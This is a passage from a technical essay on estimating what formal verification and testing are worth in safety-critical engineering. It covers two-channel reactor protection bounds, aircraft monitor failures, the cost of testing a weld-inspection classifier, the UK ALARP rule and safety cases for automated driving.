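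Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, took a step in this direction by separating a claim from the confidence that evidence gives it. Testing might give 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Formal analysis might give 99.9% confidence that a program never produces a certain kind of error. The second claim has no failure rate in it, and all the doubt is about the analysis. Two years later, Rushby showed how to put that doubt into a risk estimate:

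P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first product is zero, because a perfect program doesn't fail. At worst, an imperfect program fails every time, so the chance of failure is no greater than the chance of imperfection. To interpret the chance of imperfection, Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The chance is the share of those programs with at least one fault that matters. It is higher for hard tasks and lower for teams that verify their programs well.

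For a single program, this approach doesn't get an assessor to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose she puts the chance of imperfection at 10⁻⁴ and concludes from testing that the program, if imperfect, fails at most once in 10,000 hours. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high. The approach is more useful when a second component is designed to catch the first one's failures.

### The two-channel bound

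Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to be shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

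Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × p_B
= p_A × p_B

The first line is an inequality because an imperfect B would still handle some of the demands that A misses. Littlewood and Rushby assume instead that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last line follows because, once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this demand.

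That step is valid because B is either perfect or not, regardless of how hard the demand is. It would be wrong if p_B were B's failure probability, because a demand on which A fails is probably a hard one, and B is then more likely to fail too.

With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻¹, the bound is 10⁻⁴. If engineers verify B well enough to cut p_B to 10⁻², the bound drops to 10⁻⁵. They could get the same bound by making A ten times more reliable instead.

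The derivation assumes that the safety requirements are right and that the channels share hardly any machinery. It also treats p_A and p_B as known, but in practice an assessor is uncertain about both, and her beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose she thinks the project is equally likely to have gone well, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or badly, with p_A = 0.0019 and p_B = 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so multiplying the averages understates the bound by almost half.

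Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a link is the worry that both channels share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. They give the shared fault its own probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if the fault exists. The bound becomes approximately C + P_A × P_B, where C, P_A and P_B are the assessor's average beliefs. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. If P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

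C greatly affects what a proof is worth. The table below is for a hypothetical plant with one demand a year, where an accident would cost $10 billion.

| Chance that B is imperfect | Bound without C | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ | Expected loss a year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | $1.1 million |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | $200,000 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | $110,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | $100,000 |

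The first tenfold improvement in B reduces the bound on the loss by $900,000 a year, the second by $90,000, and all further improvements together by $10,000. After the first improvement, the owner should probably spend the money on checking the requirements instead.

The bound is pessimistic, which is fine for showing that a system is safe enough, but it exaggerates what a proof is worth. If an imperfect B would actually catch nine in ten of the demands that A misses, the first improvement saves $90,000 a year instead of $900,000. An analyst who wants a ceiling value therefore needs an estimate of how well an imperfect B performs, which the bound was designed not to require.

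### Monitors that miss a danger or act without one

Aircraft systems often have to keep running, so designers use a variant called a monitored architecture. One complex channel does all the work, and a simple monitor watches it and raises an alarm if it breaks a safety rule. Other systems then ignore the complex channel and make up for its loss. The monitor can fail by omission, when it misses a danger, or by commission, when it raises an alarm without one. Littlewood and Rushby price both errors in one formula, given here in simpler notation:

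Risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × P₂)

The first half is the cost of missed dangers. F is the rate at which the main channel breaks a safety rule, P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and c₁ is the cost of each miss. The second half is the cost of false alarms. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, G is the rate at which it raises them if it has such a fault, and c₂ is the cost of each one. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of misses and false alarms, respectively, that come from shared parts, such as a sensor that both channels read.

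A miss needs two things to go wrong and a false alarm only one, so a modest P₁ of about 10⁻³ greatly reduces the risk from misses. False alarms with serious consequences might require a P₂ as low as 10⁻⁶, which is very hard to support with a proof. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a P₂ of about 10⁻³ could be enough if failure-free testing of the monitor supports a G of about 10⁻³.

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, which its designers had considered implausible, so a monitor flagged the data bus reporting those roll rates as faulty. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the displays.

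This monitor worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have changed the outcome. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design for this job, because implausible data do not reliably indicate a broken bus and a mistaken reset is dangerous.

In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but it had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but another computer discarded its warnings unless both control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among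 the tanks, a rule taken from the aircraft's safety case rather than from the software's own requirements. Such a monitor would have raised the alarm much earlier, and false alarms would have done little harm because the pilots would only have had to work through a checklist.

Both incidents began with mistaken requirements, which Rushby believes are the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. An analyst who estimates a proof's ceiling value from accident reports should exclude such failures, unless writing the specification would have exposed the mistake. In aviation, this may exclude most of the reported failures.

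### Proving the monitor or the main channel

F and P₁ are multiplied in the formula, so a tenfold reduction in either cuts that part of the risk by the same amount. The monitor is usually far smaller and takes far less work to prove, so it seems the better choice for verification. Aviation guidelines similarly suggest that a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can serve as a Level A system.

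As with a safety kernel, however, even a correct intervention has a drawback. The aircraft temporarily loses the use of the main channel, and the formula leaves out this loss. Improving the main channel, rather than the monitor, reduces the number of these interruptions.

A hypothetical fleet flies ten million hours. Its main channel breaks a safety rule once every 100,000 hours, or 100 times in all. A monitor is meant to catch these violations, and each one it misses costs $500 million. The monitor has a 1% chance of a fault that makes it miss dangers and a 1% chance of a fault that makes it raise a false alarm every 10,000 hours. A proof of the monitor cuts both chances to 0.1%, and a proof of the main channel cuts its violations to a tenth. Shared sensors add $5 million to the expected cost of misses in every case, and every alarm, true or false, causes an interruption.

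| Expected cost over the fleet's life, $ million | Missed dangers | Total if an interruption costs $0.1 million | Total if an interruption costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither proved | 505 | 516 | 1,055 |
| Monitor proved | 55 | 65 | 560 |
| Main channel proved | 55 | 57 | 155 |
| Both proved | 10 | 11 | 65 |

If interruptions are cheap, proving the monitor saves $451 million and proving the main channel saves $459 million, so the company should choose whichever proof costs less. Once the monitor is proved, proving the main channel saves another $54 million. If that second proof costs $100 million, the company should stop at the monitor. If interruptions cost $5 million each, the second proof saves $495 million, so the company should buy both.

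These savings are probably too high, because every aircraft runs the same software. The expected cost of misses with an unproved monitor comes from a 1% chance of a fault that causes 100 disasters, and no airline would keep flying after the first few. If regulators grounded the fleet after two, the expected cost of misses from monitor faults would fall from $500 million to $10 million, and proving the monitor would save $9 million of that. Proving the main channel would save almost none of it, since ten violations are still more than enough to cause two disasters. This strengthens the case for starting with the monitor, although both proofs are worth much less.

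### Can anyone justify the number?

One objection is that nobody knows the probability that a program is free of faults. No one has a large sample of verified monitors in which to count the faulty ones, and a monitor that runs for years without failing may still have a fault that nothing has triggered.

Littlewood and Rushby largely accept this. They write that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so they have little idea what values assessors would choose. They used 10⁻² in their example because they consider it very conservative, and they think values down to 10⁻⁴ are credible. Their main reply is that regulators already rely on such judgements without stating them. Software built to the higher levels of DO-178B is used in aircraft for functions that require failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour. No test could have established those rates, yet the software has performed well in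 service. They believe a likely explanation is that much of it is perfect in their sense. They also cite an argument by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo that a long run without failures should increase our belief that a program is perfect more than our belief that it fails very rarely.

The record is encouraging but does not establish how likely a program is to be perfect. Rushby himself mentions that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found bugs in avionics software that had already passed the checks for Level A. These bugs show that the Level A process misses some mistakes, but a bug need not cause a critical failure, so the programs may still have been perfect in the required sense.

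Rushby divided a target of 10⁻⁴ for the chance of a fault among its possible sources. He would allot most of it to the risks that the formal specification doesn't mean what its writers intended and that the analysis left something out, and only about 10⁻⁵ to the possibility that the proof tool is wrong. He knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had gone on to be used elsewhere, though non-specialists tend to worry most about the tool. By contrast, when researchers ran automated checks on a number of specifications that people had written without such tools, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby proposes checking a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, and he thinks that enough of this could justify 10⁻⁴.

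That seems optimistic, since it implies that only one such specification in 10,000 would be wrong. His budget also leaves out wrong requirements, because he regards them as a flaw in the safety case rather than in the proof. The two-channel formula can include them in C, but an analyst who uses his figure for a single program has to add them. The difference between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻² is easier to defend, because a review of a few hundred past projects could at least show whether it was roughly right. That difference also accounts for nearly all the money in the nuclear example.

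Ladkin (2005) argued that nobody can demonstrate ultra-low rates of dangerous failure and that it is best to stop claiming them. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) made a similar case in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, holding that statistical evaluation cannot establish in advance that software meets demanding safety requirements. Derek Jones replied that the 1993 paper behind this view shows only that doing so would take a lot of work. For a company choosing what to pay for, the difference between impossible and laborious hardly matters when the work takes 11,000 years, but it matters a good deal for a target of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴.

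In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability figures are important for showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. He also argues that engineers can obtain them in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require them, and a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

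Later work has tried to ask less of the assessor. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) let her state her beliefs about each channel separately, without saying how those beliefs are linked, but the resulting answer is more pessimistic. Littlewood and Rushby sum up one result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If she is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. A second 2013 paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo, *Conservative Bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System*, starts from her probability that the two channels do no worse together than independent channels would. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one.

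A confidence statement of this kind is hard to use in a cost estimate, which needs an average failure probability. If an assessor is 85% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, there is a 15% chance that it is higher, and it could be as high as 1. In that worst case, the average is about 0.15 per demand. To estimate what a proof is worth in money, the assessor still has to judge how high the failure probability would be if it were above 10⁻⁸.

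## Pricing the verification of an engineering model before it is used

Many engineering models make mistakes often enough for tests to measure their error rate, whereas nobody can run flight software long enough to measure how often it fails. An analyst can use a model's test results to estimate what more testing would be worth. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco and colleagues do this for a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Here, verification means testing the network on more images with known answers, not formal proof.

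A flaw in a weld can grow until a pressure vessel or pipeline fails, so inspectors examine radiographs of some or all of the welds in a project. They take minutes per image and get tired. The network instantly classifies each radiograph as showing no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach all the way through the joint).

The operator can choose between three strategies. With manual evaluation, an inspector examines every radiograph. With automated evaluation, the operator repairs whatever the network reports. With the hybrid strategy, an inspector checks only the radiographs that the network classes as cracking or lack of penetration, and the operator accepts the network's classification of the rest. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* describes a similar arrangement, in which a person decides when the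 classifier returns "uncertain".

### The cost of each strategy

Manual evaluation costs £350 per radiograph. Repairs cost £500 for porosity, £1,000 for cracking and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If the network names the wrong defect, the operator pays for both the wrong repair and the right one. If it reports no anomaly in a damaged weld, the operator repairs nothing, and the calculation assumes that the weld later fails.

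Missing a lack of penetration incurs the full cost of a failure, while missing cracking incurs half that cost and missing porosity a tenth. About three in four failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average, which makes the overall average £97,500. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from accident data.

The error rates come from a test on 246 radiographs:

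| Weld's true condition | Radiographs tested | Classed correctly | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | 4 classed as porosity, 1 as cracking |
| Cracked | 64 | 62 | 2 classed as sound |
| Porous | 45 | 37 | 7 classed as sound, 1 as lack of penetration |
| Lacking penetration | 60 | 60 | None |

The network caught all 60 cases of lack of penetration, but it may not catch every future case. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore start from a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding four imaginary radiographs of each condition, one for each possible output. This puts the chance of missing a lack of penetration at 1 in 64 instead of zero.

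The expected cost of a strategy for a weld in condition s is:

R(s) = Σ Pr(o | s) × C(o, s)

Here o is the network's output, Pr(o | s) is the chance of that output for a weld in condition s, and C(o, s) is the cost of what follows. The symbol Σ means adding up over all four outputs. For a weld that lacks penetration, automated evaluation costs:

(61/64 × £3,000) + (1/64 × £97,500) + (1/64 × £4,000) + (1/64 × £3,500) ≈ £4,500

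The terms are, in order, a correct repair, a miss, an unnecessary repair for cracking before the right one, and an unnecessary repair for porosity before the right one. Manual evaluation costs £3,350, which is the inspection plus the repair, because the calculation assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. The paper gives these expected costs per radiograph:

| True condition | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
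|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid strategy is cheapest for sound welds, and manual evaluation is cheapest for each kind of damage. The porosity figures don't quite match the test results, which give about £2,150 for automated evaluation and £2,030 for hybrid, but the ranking is the same.

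### What further testing is worth

The value of more testing follows from the general formula for the value of information, with costs in place of payoffs:

C_prior = min_m E_θ[ R_m(θ) ]

C_preposterior = E_z[ min_m E_θ|z[ R_m(θ) ] ]

VoI = C_prior − C_preposterior

Here m is a strategy, θ stands for the network's true error rates, and z is the result of a new test. The first line is the expected cost of choosing a strategy now, and the second is the expected cost of choosing after the test. Perfect verification would reveal θ exactly.

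Di Francesco and colleagues find that perfect verification is worth the most for lack of penetration, at up to £5,107 for a project with 100 such radiographs, or about £51 each. They explain that the strategies have similar expected costs here, so a small change in the estimated error rates can change which one is chosen. The expected cost of manual evaluation is £1,152 lower than that of the next best strategy for lack of penetration, compared with £1,433 lower for porosity and £1,806 lower for cracking.

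A small cost difference between strategies doesn't by itself make verification valuable, though. For sound welds, the hybrid strategy is only £49 cheaper than automation, yet perfect verification is worth practically nothing. When the network wrongly reports cracking or lack of penetration, the hybrid strategy leads to a £350 inspection, whereas automation leads to a needless repair costing £1,000 or £3,000. The hybrid strategy is therefore at least as cheap as automation at any error rate. Manual evaluation would be cheaper than the hybrid strategy only if the network reported porosity in about 70% of sound welds, and in the test it did so in 4 out of 77.

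The test leaves real doubt about the best strategy for welds with lack of penetration. Automation is cheaper than manual evaluation if the network misses fewer than about 1 in 290 of these welds. Given the test results and the prior, there is just under a one in five chance that it does, and in that case the average saving would be about £170 per weld. Multiplying the chance by the saving gives a value of about £33 per weld.

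A better limit on what the operator should pay for verification is about £33 per radiograph, which is less than the paper's £51. The paper's inputs give £51 only if perfect verification also reveals how much each failure would cost, which no test of an image classifier can do.

A more severe hazard makes preventing failure more valuable but can make testing less valuable. If failures cost ten times as much, the value of testing drops from £33 to about £3, because manual evaluation is then so clearly the better choice that only evidence of a nearly perfect network could change it. An operator who spends her whole testing budget on the most severe hazard may therefore learn nothing that affects her decision.

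Real tests are also much less informative than perfect ones. The network would have to classify another 211 radiographs of welds that lack penetration without a mistake before automation had the lower expected cost. If an inspector has to label each image at the usual £350, the test would cost £73,850. Even a perfect test would not be worth that much unless the project had more than 2,200 such welds. Existing collections of labelled images would make the test much cheaper.

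The assumption that inspectors are perfect matters even more. Di Francesco and colleagues call it unrealistic but use it because it sets the hardest benchmark for the network. If inspectors miss one lack-of-penetration defect in 100, the expected cost of manual evaluation rises to £4,295, close to the cost of automation, and the value of learning the network's error rates rises from £33 to about £415 per weld. An operator would benefit from finding out how often her inspectors make mistakes before she pays to test the network.

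She also has to choose one strategy for the whole project rather than one for each kind of defect, because she doesn't know which welds have which defects until somebody inspects them. The best strategy depends on how common the defects are. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid strategy becomes cheaper than manual evaluation once about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

Suppose 90% of the welds are sound. The expected cost per radiograph is then £500 for manual evaluation, £419 for automation and £391 for the hybrid strategy. Learning that the network rarely misses lack of penetration would no longer change the choice, because a miss costs the same under the hybrid strategy as under automation. But if the network misses more than about 5% of welds with this defect, the operator should go back to manual evaluation. The chance of this is about 4%, and learning the miss rate is worth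 about £1.80 per radiograph, or £1,800 for a project with 1,000 welds.

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Di Francesco and colleagues say that model risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once further verification would cost more than it is worth. British law requires more. The legal test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk being much the smaller.

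*ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, contrasts the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ordinary analysis, a company adopts a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs, whereas under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The company may therefore have to buy a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents, and it also has the burden of proof. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve the apparent conflict between the two rules.

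No formula determines when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. At the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, these casualties come to about £37 million. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life, so eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. According to the checklist, the company is unlikely to have to spend more than ten times that amount, so it might have to spend up to about £93,000. The company has to justify using a smaller multiple.

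The law also constrains the calculation. HSE doesn't accept a company's inability to afford a measure as a reason for leaving it out. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. The company also can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify ignoring established good practice, and the analysis alone isn't enough to make an ALARP case.

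The two rules can lead to different choices for the welds. In the project with 90% sound welds, manual evaluation costs about £290 more per radiograph than the hybrid strategy in inspections and repairs, and it prevents about £180 of expected failure costs. Under the ordinary rule, the operator should choose the hybrid strategy. Under the other rule, she must use manual evaluation if all the failure costs are harm to people and the right factor is two, because the extra cost is 1.6 times the benefit.

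If half the failure costs are damage to property, HSE's method subtracts that half from the cost of the measure instead of counting it as a safety benefit. Manual evaluation then costs about £200 to prevent £90 of harm to people, a ratio of 2.2, which is above a factor of two but below a factor of three. The paper doesn't divide its failure costs between people and property, so an operator would have to do this before using the calculation in an ALARP argument.

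In the paper's lack-of-penetration example, the best choice on present knowledge is already a perfect inspector, so more testing can't make these welds safer. It can only show that the network is good enough to make the £350 inspection unnecessary. With a gross disproportion factor of three, the network would need a run of about 770 radiographs without a mistake, instead of 211, to justify switching to it.

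The British rule may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review, found in its interim report that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encourage risk aversion. Its final report recommended that the government direct nuclear and environmental regulators on how to interpret ALARP, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the taskforce's recommendation on health and safety risk to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. The government plans to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027, but Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some clarifications of how to define risk are more than 90 days late.

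### Pricing rare disasters

The weld calculation uses measured error rates but assumed failure costs. For rare disasters, it is also hard to estimate how many a measure would prevent. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, argues that analysts can't reliably quantify that benefit. He wrote the paper for the US Chemical Safety Board after the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. The question was whether the United States should require safety cases from offshore operators, as Britain and Norway do.

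Two North Sea disasters in the 1980s each killed more than 100 people: the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland rig and the fire on the Piper Alpha platform. Britain and Norway then introduced safety case rules, and no accident on that scale happened in the following 25 years. The old rate would have produced about six. Two accidents are too few to establish a rate, however, so this is not strong evidence that the rules reduced the risk. Even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 6% chance that two disasters in 33 years both fell in the first eight. The definition of a disaster also matters, because the count leaves out a platform that sank in 1991 with nobody on board.

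When the European Commission proposed similar rules after Macondo, its analysts assumed that safety cases would halve the cost of major accidents. They based this on British injury and fatality rates, which had fallen by half. Hopkins objects that these rates mostly reflect everyday hazards such as falls, and that companies often have excellent injury records right up to a disaster. Oil and gas leaks are better evidence because they can lead to major accidents. Significant and major leaks also fell by at least half, so the risk probably fell, but nobody can say by how much.

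The costs of a disaster are uncertain too. The Commission counted clean-up, compensation and lost equipment, but not the effects on oil prices, pension funds or other industries. It valued each life at $2.4 million, so deaths hardly affected its total, although saving lives is a main reason for the rules.

Hopkins mentions a rule of thumb that values deaths in a single accident by the square of their number, so that 100 deaths together are as bad as 10,000 separate ones. He doesn't recommend using it in calculations. In HSE's chemical plant example, it would raise the benefit of eliminating the explosion from £9,283 to about £136,000. HSE expects the disproportion factor to reflect society's greater aversion to accidents that kill many people at once, so an analyst who also squared the deaths would count that aversion twice.

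Hopkins would instead justify safety case rules by appealing to values. On this view, polluters should pay for preventing pollution, and citizens have a right to protection from corporate negligence, whatever the result of a calculation. These are reasonable arguments for having a law, but they give little help to an engineer who has the budget for two proofs and a list of 40 properties that all protect people.

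Miller (2022), in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, is sceptical of risk calculations in general. He managed risk models for 20 offshore installations and a chemical plant until an explosion destroyed the plant's water treatment building, which the models had treated as outside the danger area. Flammable liquid had entered the water system, and an electric heater ignited the vapour. Miller also cites two large studies that found the results of such models could not be trusted to within a range of four orders of magnitude.

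If the true benefit in HSE's example could be 100 times higher or lower than the estimate, it lies between £93 and £930,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, the calculation could then safely rule out only measures that cost more than about £9 million. The water treatment building is a more serious problem, because no margin of error allows for a hazard that nobody put in the model. A cost-benefit calculation can help an engineer choose between the hazards on her list, but she needs other methods, including a walk around the plant, to find hazards missing from it.

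For known hazards, the analyst can often work backwards from the cost of a guarantee instead of estimating its benefit. Hopkins puts the cost of the Macondo disaster at $40 billion, so a $40 million guarantee breaks even if it reduces the chance of one such disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, but engineers can discuss whether it is plausible, and sometimes the answer is obvious.

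The same approach works for the welds. With the paper's other inputs unchanged, manual evaluation is the cheapest strategy for lack of penetration as long as a missed weld costs more than about £24,000 on average. The operator would make the same choice at £50,000 as at £500,000, so she doesn't need an exact figure. But she does need to question the assumption that every missed weld fails, because if only one in ten did, the average cost of a miss would be £9,750 and automation would be cheaper.

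## Automated driving and the safety case

Engineers who follow conventional safety standards decide how much to verify based on how much harm a failure could do, and they don't usually estimate what the evidence will cost. They list the hazards, write requirements that would prevent them, and give each component an integrity level, a grade that rises with the harm the component could cause. The level determines how rigorously they have to build and check the component. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) mentions two common scales: Safety Integrity Levels, which run from 1 to 4, and Design Assurance Levels, which run from E to A. Car makers have their own scale in ISO 26262, which runs from ASIL A to ASIL D.

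According to slides by Rushby (2017), DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, sets 71 objectives for Level A flight software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but developers must meet 33 of them "with independence", meaning that somebody else checks the work, compared with 21 at Level B.

An integrity level applies to a whole component, so engineers can use it to decide how thoroughly to check a car's braking software, but not which of the software's properties to prove first.

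### From a pedestrian to a requirement

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to machines that make their own decisions. SACE is a University of York method for building a safety case while the machine is still in development. The hazard of a driverless car hitting a pedestrian shows how it works.

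Engineers first describe where the car will operate, in enough detail to capture differences that affect safety. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, for example, they should list children and adults separately. They then describe each hazardous scenario as an activity, a state of the surroundings and a decision. In one scenario, the car is driving along a city street, a pedestrian is standing near the kerb, and the car keeps its speed. This decision can be fatal even if the pedestrian steps out several seconds later, because by then the car can no longer stop in time.

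For each decision, engineers compare the car's actual surroundings with the car's model of them. In SACE's roundabout example, a car that detects a nonexistent cyclist may stop unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may run into it. Such stops reduce the ceiling value of a guarantee about pedestrians.

Engineers then write safety requirements for the car as a whole and break them down into requirements for its components. To do this, they need a definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE does not provide. The UK Law Commission asked the public to choose between three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority.

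*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* uses numbers instead. It sets a minimum average time between collisions for each range of impact speeds, based on Swedish injury data and an estimate of the hours people drive. It also assumes how often a pedestrian gets in the car's way, which on an urban road at 50 km/h is once in 1,000 hours. Dividing this exposure time by the required time between collisions gives the highest acceptable chance that an encounter ends in a collision:

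| Speed of impact | Required average time between collisions | Highest acceptable chance per encounter, urban road at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 1 million |

An earlier method used the same limits to decide how fast a finished car may drive. On urban roads with a speed of 70 km/h, the paper assumes one encounter with a pedestrian in 10,000 hours. If a car driving at 60 km/h has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10–20 km/h, such collisions happen every 200,000 hours on average. This exceeds the limit of one in a million hours, so the car has to go slower. The 2022 paper is about how engineers could instead design a car that is safe at the higher speed.

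### What the proof would add

The paper divides the car into three components, for sensing, planning and acting. The guarantee is that there are no impacts with pedestrians, and it depends on four assumptions:

- **Surroundings:** the car never reverses, and pedestrians cross at a speed between 0 and 10 (the paper gives no unit).
- **Sensing:** the car never places a pedestrian within sensor range more than a set distance farther ahead than he really is, and never places somebody in front of the car behind it.
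- **Planning:** the car brakes as hard as it can whenever the situation is unsafe, for example because it might soon be unable to stop in time.
- **Acting:** the car's actual acceleration exceeds the acceleration it requested by no more than a set amount.

The paper doesn't carry out a proof. It assumes that one exists and works out what the proof would contribute to the safety case.

It sets out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw a safety case as a diagram. "Goals" are claims, "strategies" explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and "solutions" are items of evidence. Other symbols give the context for a claim or mark a claim that still needs support. The top goal is that the car is safe for pedestrians. This divides into five goals, one for each range of impact speeds, and each of those divides again by type of road. One of the resulting goals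 is that at most 1% of encounters end in an impact below 10 km/h.

The proof supports this goal only in part, because it shows that no impact happens in the model. Three more goals limit how often the real components break their assumptions. If every assumption holds there is no impact, so every impact involves at least one broken assumption. Therefore:

P(impact) ≤ p_sense + p_plan + p_act

Each p is the probability that a component breaks its assumption during an encounter. The bound holds even if the components tend to fail together. The three probabilities in the paper are arbitrary, except that they must add up to no more than 1%.

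The bound should have a fourth term, because the assumption about the surroundings can also fail. The paper gives no evidence or probability for this assumption, though it says that somebody must validate it on real roads. In this simple model, a pedestrian who turns back halfway across breaks the assumption, because his speed becomes negative. If one pedestrian in 50 did something the model excludes, the bound would be at least 2%, so it could not support a 1% goal however good the components were.

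The range of impact speeds is a bigger problem. The proof doesn't show how fast the car will be going if an assumption fails. For impacts below 10 km/h, it is enough for assumptions to fail in fewer than 1% of encounters, but for impacts above 40 km/h, the same argument requires fewer than one in a million. To be 95% confident of meeting these limits, engineers would need about 300 staged encounters without a failed assumption for the first and about three million for the second. They could avoid this by showing that the car still slows down a lot when an assumption fails, but then they would have to study impact speeds, which is work that the proof should save, according to the paper.

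The proof could still save a lot of testing. Without it, engineers have to test the complete car while it is moving, because each decision changes what happens next. The proof lets them check most of the sensing requirement against recorded data instead. They can start recording before the rest of the car exists, and the recordings remain useful when the planning software changes. They still have to test acceleration on a moving car, but can do so separately from the other components. An analyst should compare these savings with the cost of the proof.

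The paper warns that proof may be worth its cost for only some requirements, judged against the cost of the verification it would replace. A component that is hard to model may force an expensive redesign. But writing formal requirements early can expose contradictions that would cost much more to find when testing the finished car. The paper calls for case studies of complex systems, and without them nobody can say how often the savings would exceed the cost.

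### Where the estimate fits

In SACE, engineers choose testing, formal verification or both, and must justify the choice. Simulation lets them test rare and dangerous situations cheaply, if it is realistic. If they rely on a proof, they must show that the model resembles the car and that the formal property captures the original requirement. Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal methods cautiously and only alongside testing.

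Their instructions for choosing a verification strategy include no rule for weighing cost against benefit. The staged estimate could provide one. The best time to make the estimate is after engineers have broken down the requirements but before they write the verification plan, when they know which properties matter and have not yet committed the money.

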